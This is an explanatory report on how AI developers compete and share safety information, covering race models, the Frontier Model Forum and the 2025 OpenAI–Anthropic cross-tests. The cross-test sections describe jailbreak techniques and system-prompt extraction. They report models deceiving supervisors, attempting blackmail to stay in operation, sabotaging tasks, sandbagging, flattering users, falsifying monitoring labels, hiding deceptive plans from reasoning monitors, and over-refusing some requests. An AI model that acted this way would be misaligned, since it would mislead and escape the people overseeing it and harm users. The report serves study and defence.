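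Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their argument with historical cases. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted of a large missile force without showing it, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own force, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Reliable information might have prevented some of this build-up. By contrast, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed that the race was close and made the United States hurry. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and each has other possible explanations.

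They also expect decisiveness to rise as a technology gets closer. Physicists in several countries published important results on nuclear fission until around 1940, when a bomb began to look achievable. If AI follows the same pattern, telling rivals who is ahead could be harmless or helpful early on but dangerous near the end, when developers may most want to know.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined another version, in which the loser's safety also affects the risk. This version is relevant to AI because several companies already have powerful models in use. Both sides generally invested less in safety and the risk rose, because each bore the full cost of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit.

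### Objections to the race picture

Customers might remove the dilemma by punishing careless developers, but only if they find out about the carelessness often enough. In the first table, an accident hurts both developers equally. Suppose cutting testing also costs a developer 15 in lost sales. Cutting testing alone is then worth 45 instead of 60, so mutual testing becomes stable. If customers discover only a third of the cases, however, the expected loss is 5, cutting testing alone is worth 55, and the dilemma returns.

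*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who share the market in proportion to their speed, but a developer that customers catch ignoring safety loses its whole share. An experiment suggests that such personal risk doesn't remove the pressure to neglect safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple race in which unsafe choices endangered mainly the player who made them, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned the analyses that produced this result in advance, and the game was much shorter and simpler than real competition.

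Insurance could make carelessness more expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes legally requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would enforce minimum precautions. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers could jointly own the insurer and police one another through it. Both ideas would work by changing the payoffs in the first table, which trust alone can't do.

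Another objection is that talk of a race helps to create one. Askell and colleagues themselves warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could be self-fulfilling, and that needlessly hostile language could start a spiral of distrust. The newsletter essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes the related point that a precaution that seems reasonable to one party may look like aggression to another.

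This objection is strong when racing and restraint are both stable. In the second table, A cuts testing if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to be careful, so enough talk of ruthless rivals could itself cause a race. In the first table, such talk makes no difference because A cuts testing whatever it believes. Which table is closer to reality depends on how much the companies expect to lose in an accident, and nobody has measured that well.

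Some testimony suggests that the pressure is real. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes two researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led its work on keeping AI systems under human control, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The other said that even a responsible lab could not stop rivals from cutting corners to catch up, and that this pushed everyone to speed up. These are the views of two insiders, who may not have been typical.

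The third objection is to Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the race ends when one team builds a transformative AI. So far, several AI companies have kept selling similar products and overtaking one another. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that AI development might be a race without a finish, and that companies which arrive later sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They still expected pressure to compromise on safety if being ahead brought at least a moderate advantage and the leading companies were close together.

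Recent models support them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies may race even though neither wins a final prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each of three labs keeps a valuable business if there is no catastrophe, and one also wins an extra prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, so arriving first helps but does not guarantee winning it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses.

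In Gan's model, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set the labs' speed to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The slower pace gives safety research more time to accumulate.

The difference arises because the labs compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its own research creates for the industry. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would be 12%. If the contest remained but each lab counted the full danger of its own research, the risk would be 33%. If the advantage of arriving early were halved, the risk would be 49%. So a less winner-takes-all market is safer in this model, but competition remains dangerous.

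Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the importance of the contest partly follows from how Gan set its strength. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the contest explains less of the difference.

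### Safety knowledge and news about the race

For a company deciding what to tell its rivals, the main distinction is between information about how to make AI safer and information about who is ahead. If developer A explains how it fixed a jailbreak, developer B can protect its users without learning much about A's next model. If A reveals that its next model is far better than expected, B may cut its tests to catch up. Information about who is ahead is often competitively sensitive too, so competition law and the theory of races both mostly weigh against sharing it.

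Sharing safety knowledge can still have a side effect, since companies may use the extra safety to go faster. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. But they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Speeding up cancels a quarter of the reduction, but the improvement is still worth having.

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Bostrom had feared the opposite, because openness could bring more competitors close to the lead. Gan's result assumes a fixed number of labs, no delay and no private research, and it leaves out foreign rivals who could also use the discoveries. Without those assumptions, Bostrom's worry is still reasonable. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more limited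 exchange, in which a leader shares other technical discoveries with a lagging rival if the rival gives up one dangerous kind of technology.

Companies that have agreed to be careful also need to know whether the others are keeping the agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two companies that can stop development for good. If each immediately sees when the other stops, the danger of going further eventually leads both to stop. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until there is a disaster, because a company that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time.

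Faster detection does not always help. When the companies are only moderately sure that their rival is rational, a small improvement in detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, while a larger improvement makes stopping attractive again.

It is hard for a developer to prove restraint without revealing its progress to competitors. A company may have to disclose how far it had got to show that it has stopped development. Results from tests for dangerous capabilities raise the same problem, because a high score is both a warning and a sign of progress. A developer can reduce the problem by sharing a description of the danger, the test and any known safeguard, while withholding its model's exact score and release date.

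## Sharing threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the main channel for AI developers to warn rivals about jailbreaks without revealing progress on their next models. Its six member companies have had a signed information-sharing agreement since March 2025, but the Forum has published little about what they have shared.

### From a founding promise to a signed agreement

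Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they set goals ranging from safety research to applications for fighting climate change and cancer. They also promised "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies, governments and others, modelled on the way security researchers disclose software flaws.

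Membership was open to organisations that developed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to contribute. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model. The current definition, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, compares a model with those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum says it broadened the definition to bring in more companies. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page, and the Forum still had the same six members in June 2026.

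The members also control the organisation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each company, and four of them hold policy or public-affairs posts. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

For about a year before the agreement, the Forum's staff worked with the members' lawyers and technical experts on what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. They also held some trial briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Because these briefings drew on published work, they tested the contacts between companies but not the companies' willingness to share information they would rather keep secret.

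The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* followed in March 2025, 20 months after the launch. All six members had signed.

### What the agreement covers

The agreement has three categories. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) | A tester gets past a model's safeguards by splitting a forbidden request across several languages |
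| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, including who is responsible and how they work | A security team traces attempts to steal a model to a group that is probably trying other developers too |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously | In an internal test, a new model corrects the mistakes of a novice trying to grow a dangerous virus |

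The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept its information-sharing agreement narrow. It argues that focusing on a few well-defined risks brings together the teams that can address them, and that vague mandates make useful warnings hard to find among irrelevant information. Biased answers, factual errors and everyday fraud therefore seem to fall outside the agreement.

The threat category is also narrower than its name suggests, since it covers attacks on models, not every attack carried out with a model's help. A gang that uses a chatbot to write scam emails, without tricking it, has no obvious place in the table. But the trial briefings drew on OpenAI's reports about malicious users, so members may interpret the category more broadly. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop in May 2026 that it had no part in compulsory reports to governments.

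The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum says it enables members to share information. Its public descriptions don't mention any requirement that a member who finds a serious jailbreak tell anyone.

Members may use the information they receive in nine ways, all related to safety or security. For example, they can use it to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, to inform safety research, or to write internal policies.

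### How a warning reaches another company

The Forum has described only parts of the process. A member decides that a finding fits one of the categories and submits it through the Forum's system. The member can send the attack itself as well as a description, and members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The information goes to teams that build defences at other member companies. Each recipient can test its own model and decide what to do. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

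By February 2026, the Forum had also used the agreement to turn some of this material into shared guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate purpose or an attack. For example, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a doctor or from someone planning an outbreak. Shared guidance is useful because someone refused by one company's model can try another's.

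The Forum has not published the agreement's text or said whether a sender can choose its recipients or remain anonymous, whether recipients must report back on fixes, or what happens to a company that misuses a warning. These details could determine whether a cautious company shares anything important. For example, a company might share a jailbreak with five rivals if it knew all five would fix it within a week, but not if one might leave it open for months.

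### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information", which included security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said this had helped companies make their models safer. In May it called the first year's results promising and said they had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither account gives the number of warnings or describes any specific repair.

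In the February update, the Forum also said it planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the Forum, build other channels with industry and governments, and distribute tools too sensitive to publish. In May it said it aimed to release more lessons from its information sharing over the following months. In September 2026, its publications list included new briefs on AI agents, biological risks and multilingual testing, but no new update on information sharing.

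Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) provides some outside evidence that companies share information through the Forum. It reported, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, by Chinese competitors. Because sharing also protects the companies' revenue in this case, the report provides little evidence about whether they share when it is against their interests.

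*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to Congress on 4 June 2026, lists the sharing system among the Forum's achievements, along with more than $10 million in funding for security research and evaluations. The annual report describes two rounds of grants from the AI Safety Fund, which companies and philanthropists financed together, one of $4 million to 12 recipients and one of more than $5.2 million to 11. These sums measure support for research and don't show how much information was shared.

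Most of the other figures in the testimony were about AI's hacking abilities, which Meserole argued had followed a predictable trend:

- In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93%.
- In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley used the leading models of the time to find 15 previously unknown flaws in publicly available software. Google's AI agent found about 20.
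- Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

Meserole concluded that officials who were surprised by these abilities needed better channels of information. But the evidence for the trend was public, so they apparently needed someone to explain it, which a private exchange between companies would not do.

Meserole's testimony recommended strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. As head of the Forum, he has an obvious interest in this advice, but the Forum took 20 months to reach its own agreement, which supports it. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and on when the public could see information that companies volunteer to government agencies.

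Outsiders cannot check how often members warn one another, whether all six contribute, or how quickly repairs follow. They also cannot tell whether members hold back their most serious findings, or whether a recipient would soon have found the same flaw on its own. The Forum could answer some of these questions without helping attackers by publishing the number of warnings in each category, the number of members that sent at least one, and the typical time from warning to repair. But with only six members, even these totals could embarrass some of them. If the Forum announced that four had contributed, journalists would try to identify the other two.

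### Sharing centres in cybersecurity

Companies in other industries have shared security warnings for much longer. In the United States, many do so through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), most of which serve a single industry. A hospital that notices an attack can send its centre the internet addresses the attacker used. The centre's staff check the information, compare it with other reports and alert the other members, which can then block those addresses. The health industry's centre sends out threat alerts and compiles daily reports from publicly available information, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*.

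Many security teams label the information they send using the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts a message to its individual recipients, amber generally keeps it within their organisations and those organisations' clients, green lets it circulate within a wider community, and clear sets no limit. The labels let senders specify how widely a message may be shared without negotiating a new agreement each time. Senders still have to trust recipients to follow the labels, which can't prevent forwarding.

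The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a federal law, protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, or ways of defending against one, with each other or with the government. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, lists other protections, besides limits on liability, for companies that share with the government. They keep any legal privilege in what they share, the law protects their proprietary information and exempts it from public-records requests, and regulators may not use it in enforcement.

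It is harder to establish how much members share, because a centre can have many members and issue a report every day while a few companies, or public sources, supply most of the content. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the law's liability protections through 2035. This is indirect evidence that companies value the system. They would have less reason to ask if they never shared anything, but they could also want the protection in case they share something later.

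The comparison between AI developers and banks is closest for threats. A group that tries to steal one developer's model may use the same computers against another, and a warning lets the second developer block those computers immediately. Jailbreaks are more awkward to share, because a developer that reports one is usually describing a fault in the product it sells. A bank that reports an attacker's address reveals little about its accounts or loans.

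### Why members may take more than they give

Members of any sharing centre can free-ride by benefiting from other members' warnings while sending none. Suppose each of six companies finds one flaw. A company that reports its flaw loses 3, in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other five gains 2. If all six report, each company gains 5 × 2 − 3 = 7 overall. If one stays silent while the others report, it gains 10, and the others gain 4 × 2 − 3 = 5 each. If none of them report, they all gain 0.

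The other members could expel a company that sends no warnings, but they may not know that it has done anything wrong, since it may have found nothing to report. Expelling it would also leave its customers less safe. A required minimum number of warnings would be easy to enforce, but companies could meet it with trivial ones. Meserole told Congress that sharing channels should prioritize useful information over volume.

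A company has less reason to free-ride when it benefits from its rivals' repairs. If a disaster at one developer would bring restrictions on all of them, each rival's repair might be worth 0.7 to the company that found the flaw. Five repairs would then be worth 3.5, more than the 3 it loses by reporting, so it would report the flaw even if it expected nothing in return. This is a good argument for the Forum's narrow scope, because one company's failure is most likely to hurt the whole industry when the harm is catastrophic.

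### American plans for an AI sharing centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the work to the White House's national cyber director's office, the homeland security department, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 a senior official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre apparently had not opened by early December.

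IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing centre, had welcomed the attention to threat sharing but argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres rather than creating new ones. Meserole later gave Congress much the same advice.

In July 2026, while the centre was under discussion, the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks, share information about software flaws. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, though officials did not name the companies. The group deals mainly with flaws that AI systems find in other software, whereas the Forum deals with flaws in the AI systems themselves, so one can't simply replace the other.

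The same month, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed an AI threat fusion centre, after Anthropic had slowed the release of one of its models because of the model's hacking potential. In August, an alliance backed by the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for its own Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A developer with an urgent warning might soon have to work out which of several bodies to tell, and whether they pass warnings to one another.

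In October President Trump announced a task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the government's cybersecurity agency had no visible role, even though one of its officials had spoken for the planned AI centre in February. On 12 November the task force discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. According to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), the task force adopted no rule and created no new legal protection.

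The existing protection, a 2015 law, was due to expire on 11 December 2026 under a temporary extension that Congress had passed in September. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The uncertainty matters for AI because the administration's security plans rely heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the law enables, as CNAS (2026) observed. CNAS cited a cyberattack that Anthropic had detected through its own monitoring as an example of what AI companies can tell the government.

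### Why a company may withhold a lawful warning

Even a company that is certain a warning is legal may have good reasons not to send it, such as protecting trade secrets. To explain why a jailbreak works, a developer may have to describe how it built its safeguards, and a report of a dangerous capability can reveal how far its newest model has advanced. The Forum's limits on use are meant to prevent rivals from exploiting such details. But a researcher who learns that a particular training method produced a sudden improvement can't forget it, and the sender would struggle to prove where a rival got the idea. The sender could leave out the method and describe only what the model did, but others would then find the problem harder to reproduce.

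A company may also be embarrassed that its safeguards failed. Anonymous submission, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020, would help, but members of a group of six could still guess the sender. The style of the model's answers may also identify the company. Questions about the flaw would have to go through an intermediary that understood it well enough to answer them. Anonymity also makes free-riding harder to spot, because members can't see who contributes.

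Liability is a problem for both sender and recipient. A warning creates a dated record that the sender knew about a fault, which could help someone who later sues over harm caused by the fault. A recipient that fails to act could look worse in court than if it had never received the warning. Some companies might therefore prefer not to hear about problems they can't easily fix.

Legal protection like that in the 2015 law could reduce these fears, but that law was written for cybersecurity and seems a poor fit for a discovery that a model can help someone grow a virus. Broader protection could also make it harder for victims to prove that a company had ignored a known danger. The Forum recommends that sharing a finding not by itself trigger a duty to report it to the authorities, because such a duty would lead companies to share less.

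Rivals could also use a warning to win customers from its sender. To prevent this, a trusted intermediary could test the jailbreak on every member's model and contact only the companies whose models failed. Each would learn about its own problem but not the sender's. The intermediary would need expert staff, access to the models and excellent security. The Forum's $3 million in annual revenue would not pay for much of this. A government testing institute could have more resources, but companies might worry that regulators would see the results.

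The most serious reason for secrecy is that some findings are information hazards, which are true information that could help someone cause harm. A detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone make one. Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If six companies each showed such a report to 20 people, and each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 11%. With five readers at each company, it would be about 3%.

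Under graded access, fewer people can see information that is more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the results of biological safety tests of AI into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those that should stay private. Information moves to a wider group only when there is high confidence that this is safe. For example, one AI Safety Fund grant paid for a test of whether AI can help solve practical problems in virus research, and the test's 322 questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which were awaiting a review for information hazards before publication. Graded access is difficult because somebody must decide in advance who needs the information, and a mistake could leave out a developer whose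 model is about to acquire the dangerous ability it describes.

A developer could also share a fix before disclosing the flaw it addresses. Software companies often do this so that customers can protect themselves before attackers learn the details. An AI developer could give its rivals a filter that blocks a type of dangerous request without revealing the jailbreak that made it necessary. The filter might not work on a different model, though, and the recipients could not test it properly without the jailbreak. Attackers who obtained the filter might also work out what it was designed to stop.

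Some dangerous capabilities cannot be fixed quickly. If one developer finds that its model can guide a novice through making a weapon, others may need to test their own models for the same ability, restrict access or delay a release. To test for it, they need to know what to look for, but the first developer may be afraid to reveal that information.

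## Developers testing one another's models

A developer that doesn't know which faults to look for in its model can ask a competitor to test the model. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers.

### How the companies set up the tests

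OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. All six models were already public. The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI usually left this feature on when it tested Claude.

OpenAI tested the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, but the models were still trained to refuse some requests. The results therefore describe models with weaker safeguards than ordinary customers would encounter, in deliberately difficult situations. OpenAI said it wanted to learn what kinds of bad behaviour the models were prone to, and did not try to estimate how often it would occur in real use.

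### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

**Conflicting instructions.** A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, called a system message, which should take priority over users' requests. OpenAI put a password in the system message and tried to trick each model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini, but Opus 4 once recognized in its reasoning that a request was a trick and still repeated the password.

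The Claude models also did best when users pressed them to break the system message's rules. OpenAI had built that test from conversations that exposed weaknesses in some of its own models, so it expected Claude to have an advantage.

OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks by disguising each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. But when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader, which sometimes marked a polite redirection as a failure. The Claude models were, however, vulnerable to harmful questions phrased in the past tense. When asked for the best tactics for promoting racism "in the past", both gave a list.

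**Invented facts.** Without web search, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's factual tests. OpenAI's models answered far more often and gave both more correct answers and more false ones. On one set of short questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If half of all attempted answers were wrong, a model that attempted 30 questions out of 100 would get 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that attempted 90 would get 45 right and 45 wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so the choice of measure can determine which company looks safer.

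**Deception.** OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had designed 13 staged tasks in which a model could do better by deceiving its supervisors. In one, the model could get access to a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, and then faced a situation in which the tool would have helped a great deal. OpenAI ran each task 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 deceived least often overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning turned on deceived more often.

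These averages don't show how deception was spread across tasks. A model that deceived its supervisors in every run of one task and in no others would average 7.7%, as could a model that did so occasionally in all 13. OpenAI therefore also counted the tasks with no deception and those with deception rates below 5% or 50%.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on automated conversation. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated interactions with the models. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, with about 100 turns in each. Anthropic's researchers also hand-wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

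The models differed most in how they handled misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with simulated requests to make drugs, develop biological weapons and plan terrorist attacks, often after little or no persuasion. o3 and the Claude models were much more resistant. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* notes that the system message in these tests encouraged GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to comply. This set-up is closer to a malicious business customer's than to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

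Some problems affected both companies' models. Every model was sometimes sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users too readily, and the most worrying cases involved users with delusional beliefs. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Every model would also attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. o3 wrongly refused about 4% of requests in one set of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

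In tests of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the Claude models' greater skill at long tasks in general. After adjusting for that skill, Anthropic found that o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage.

Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, which is more believable because the rating favoured a competitor. OpenAI's deception tests also favoured o3. Because the two companies used different tests, their agreement is better evidence than either report alone, though it covers only a few models in artificial situations.

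### What a rival can notice

The people who build a model usually choose what to test it for, and may overlook the same problem when building it and when testing it. Anthropic argued that researchers can design test scenarios in so many ways that "no single research team can explore the full space", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. OpenAI found that some of Anthropic's tests, including those on whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior", fell outside its own usual priorities.

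One of OpenAI's tests shows how easily testers can miss a weakness. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor that never gives away the answer, then tried to persuade it to give the answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a message about a programme director's wishes, but was more likely to accept a claim that the tutoring rules had changed. o3 had the opposite weakness. Testers who had worked only with o3 might reasonably concentrate on appeals to authority and so miss the problem in Sonnet 4.

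Suppose a developer's staff find 80 of a model's 100 serious faults. A rival whose tests catch 60% of faults, including 60% of those the staff missed, would find 12 of the remaining 20. If the rival's tests closely resembled the developer's, the rival might find only two or three. A rival with different methods can therefore be more useful than one with better versions of the same methods.

OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. The exercise seems to have confirmed known problems more than it uncovered new ones. But it did reveal a fault in OpenAI's automatic grader, which made mistakes more often with Claude's answers than with those of the models OpenAI knew best.

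### What the exercise could not show

Each company was more familiar with its own models, and this affected the comparisons. Anthropic's text-based test set-ups did not use OpenAI's API in the way OpenAI recommends, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some of Anthropic's tests also required the tester to write the beginning of a model's reply, which OpenAI did not let outsiders do. In its own tests, OpenAI left out the developer message, an extra layer of instructions that its models accept and Claude models do not. With that message, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutor test and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Leaving it out made the comparison more even, but it also made OpenAI's models look weaker than they might be in a real product.

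Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company are especially likely to make the same mistakes, so a Claude-based judge could overlook faults that Claude shares. The exercise had no independent referee who could have rescored the answers with another company's model.

Some models wrote in their reasoning that they might be being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves otherwise, and neither company could say by how much.

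The exercise covered only models that were already public, so no finding could have prevented a dangerous release. It is also easier for a company to let a rival criticise a product it has already replaced, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published. OpenAI responded to several of Anthropic's criticisms by describing improvements in the new model.

Each company wrote the report on the other's models and chose what to include. Readers cannot tell whether either company dropped an embarrassing test or softened its wording after hearing from the other. Both companies also knew they were about to publish findings on each other's models, which gave each a reason to be gentle in its criticism.

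### A second agreement that collapsed

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a more formal arrangement, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a legally binding agreement that the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier that year. Each company would test the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, through an API and would promise not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons.

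One of the obstacles Ehsan suggests is distillation, because a tester collects many answers from a rival's model. Anthropic's open-ended investigations in 2025 produced about 5,000 turns of conversation with each OpenAI model. That is probably too little to copy a model's general abilities, but a permanent testing programme would produce much more. The promise not to keep data would reduce this risk, though it would make a disputed result harder to recheck.

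A contract could also have made access more secure. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude over its terms of use after the 2025 exercise, although the companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports that in July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, urged the leading developers to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. He also wanted rivals to review models before release, with governments stepping in only as a last resort. In September he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and leading Chinese companies as possible participants. According to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), Musk argued that companies should not be left to judge their own models, that competitors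 would raise the alarm about any problem they found, and that testing could begin without a new regulator.

Musk is right that a competitor has a motive to search hard, since it gains if a rival's product is late. For the same reason, it may exaggerate what it finds. Two companies that test each other repeatedly could instead go easy on each other, each expecting the same in return. Ehsan warns that dominant developers might end up certifying one another in a way that keeps out smaller competitors without making models much safer.

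Musk also said that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. Fear of that liability could stop a company from letting rivals test its models, and Ehsan concludes that cross-testing is unlikely to last unless a rule requires it of everyone.

### Public test tools and joint research

Rival developers can cooperate on testing without a contract by releasing test tools publicly, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several that the company has released. Petri, released in October 2025, uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. A new version in January 2026 added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to recognise that they were being tested. Bloom, released in December 2025, generates sets of tests for whatever behaviour a researcher specifies. OpenAI had said after the exercise that more standard tools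 would make future rounds easier, and these tools partly meet that need. However, developers can train models to do well on published scenarios.

A developer can also test rivals' public models on its own initiative. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. It published cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring other AI systems. This work covered many more developers than the 2025 exercise, but Anthropic alone chose the tests and decided what to publish.

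Researchers from competing companies have also written papers together. In July 2025 a group including OpenAI and Anthropic staff argued that reading a model's written reasoning is an effective but fragile way to detect possible scheming. In the cross-tests published soon after, o3 usually wrote down its plans to lie, and in one test it planned to answer some questions wrongly to avoid losing abilities. Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception. In one case it wrote about crafting an explanation to avoid "any direct acknowledgment" of changes it had made without permission. A monitor that searches for stated plans to lie could therefore work on o3 but fail on Opus 4.

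Joint papers like this are relatively easy for companies to approve, because their staff can agree on a method without revealing a product. But the papers do not bind the companies. If a developer could build a better model by letting the model's written reasoning become unreadable, its competitors would be under pressure to do the same, even if their researchers had signed such a paper.

### Rivals, governments and independent evaluators

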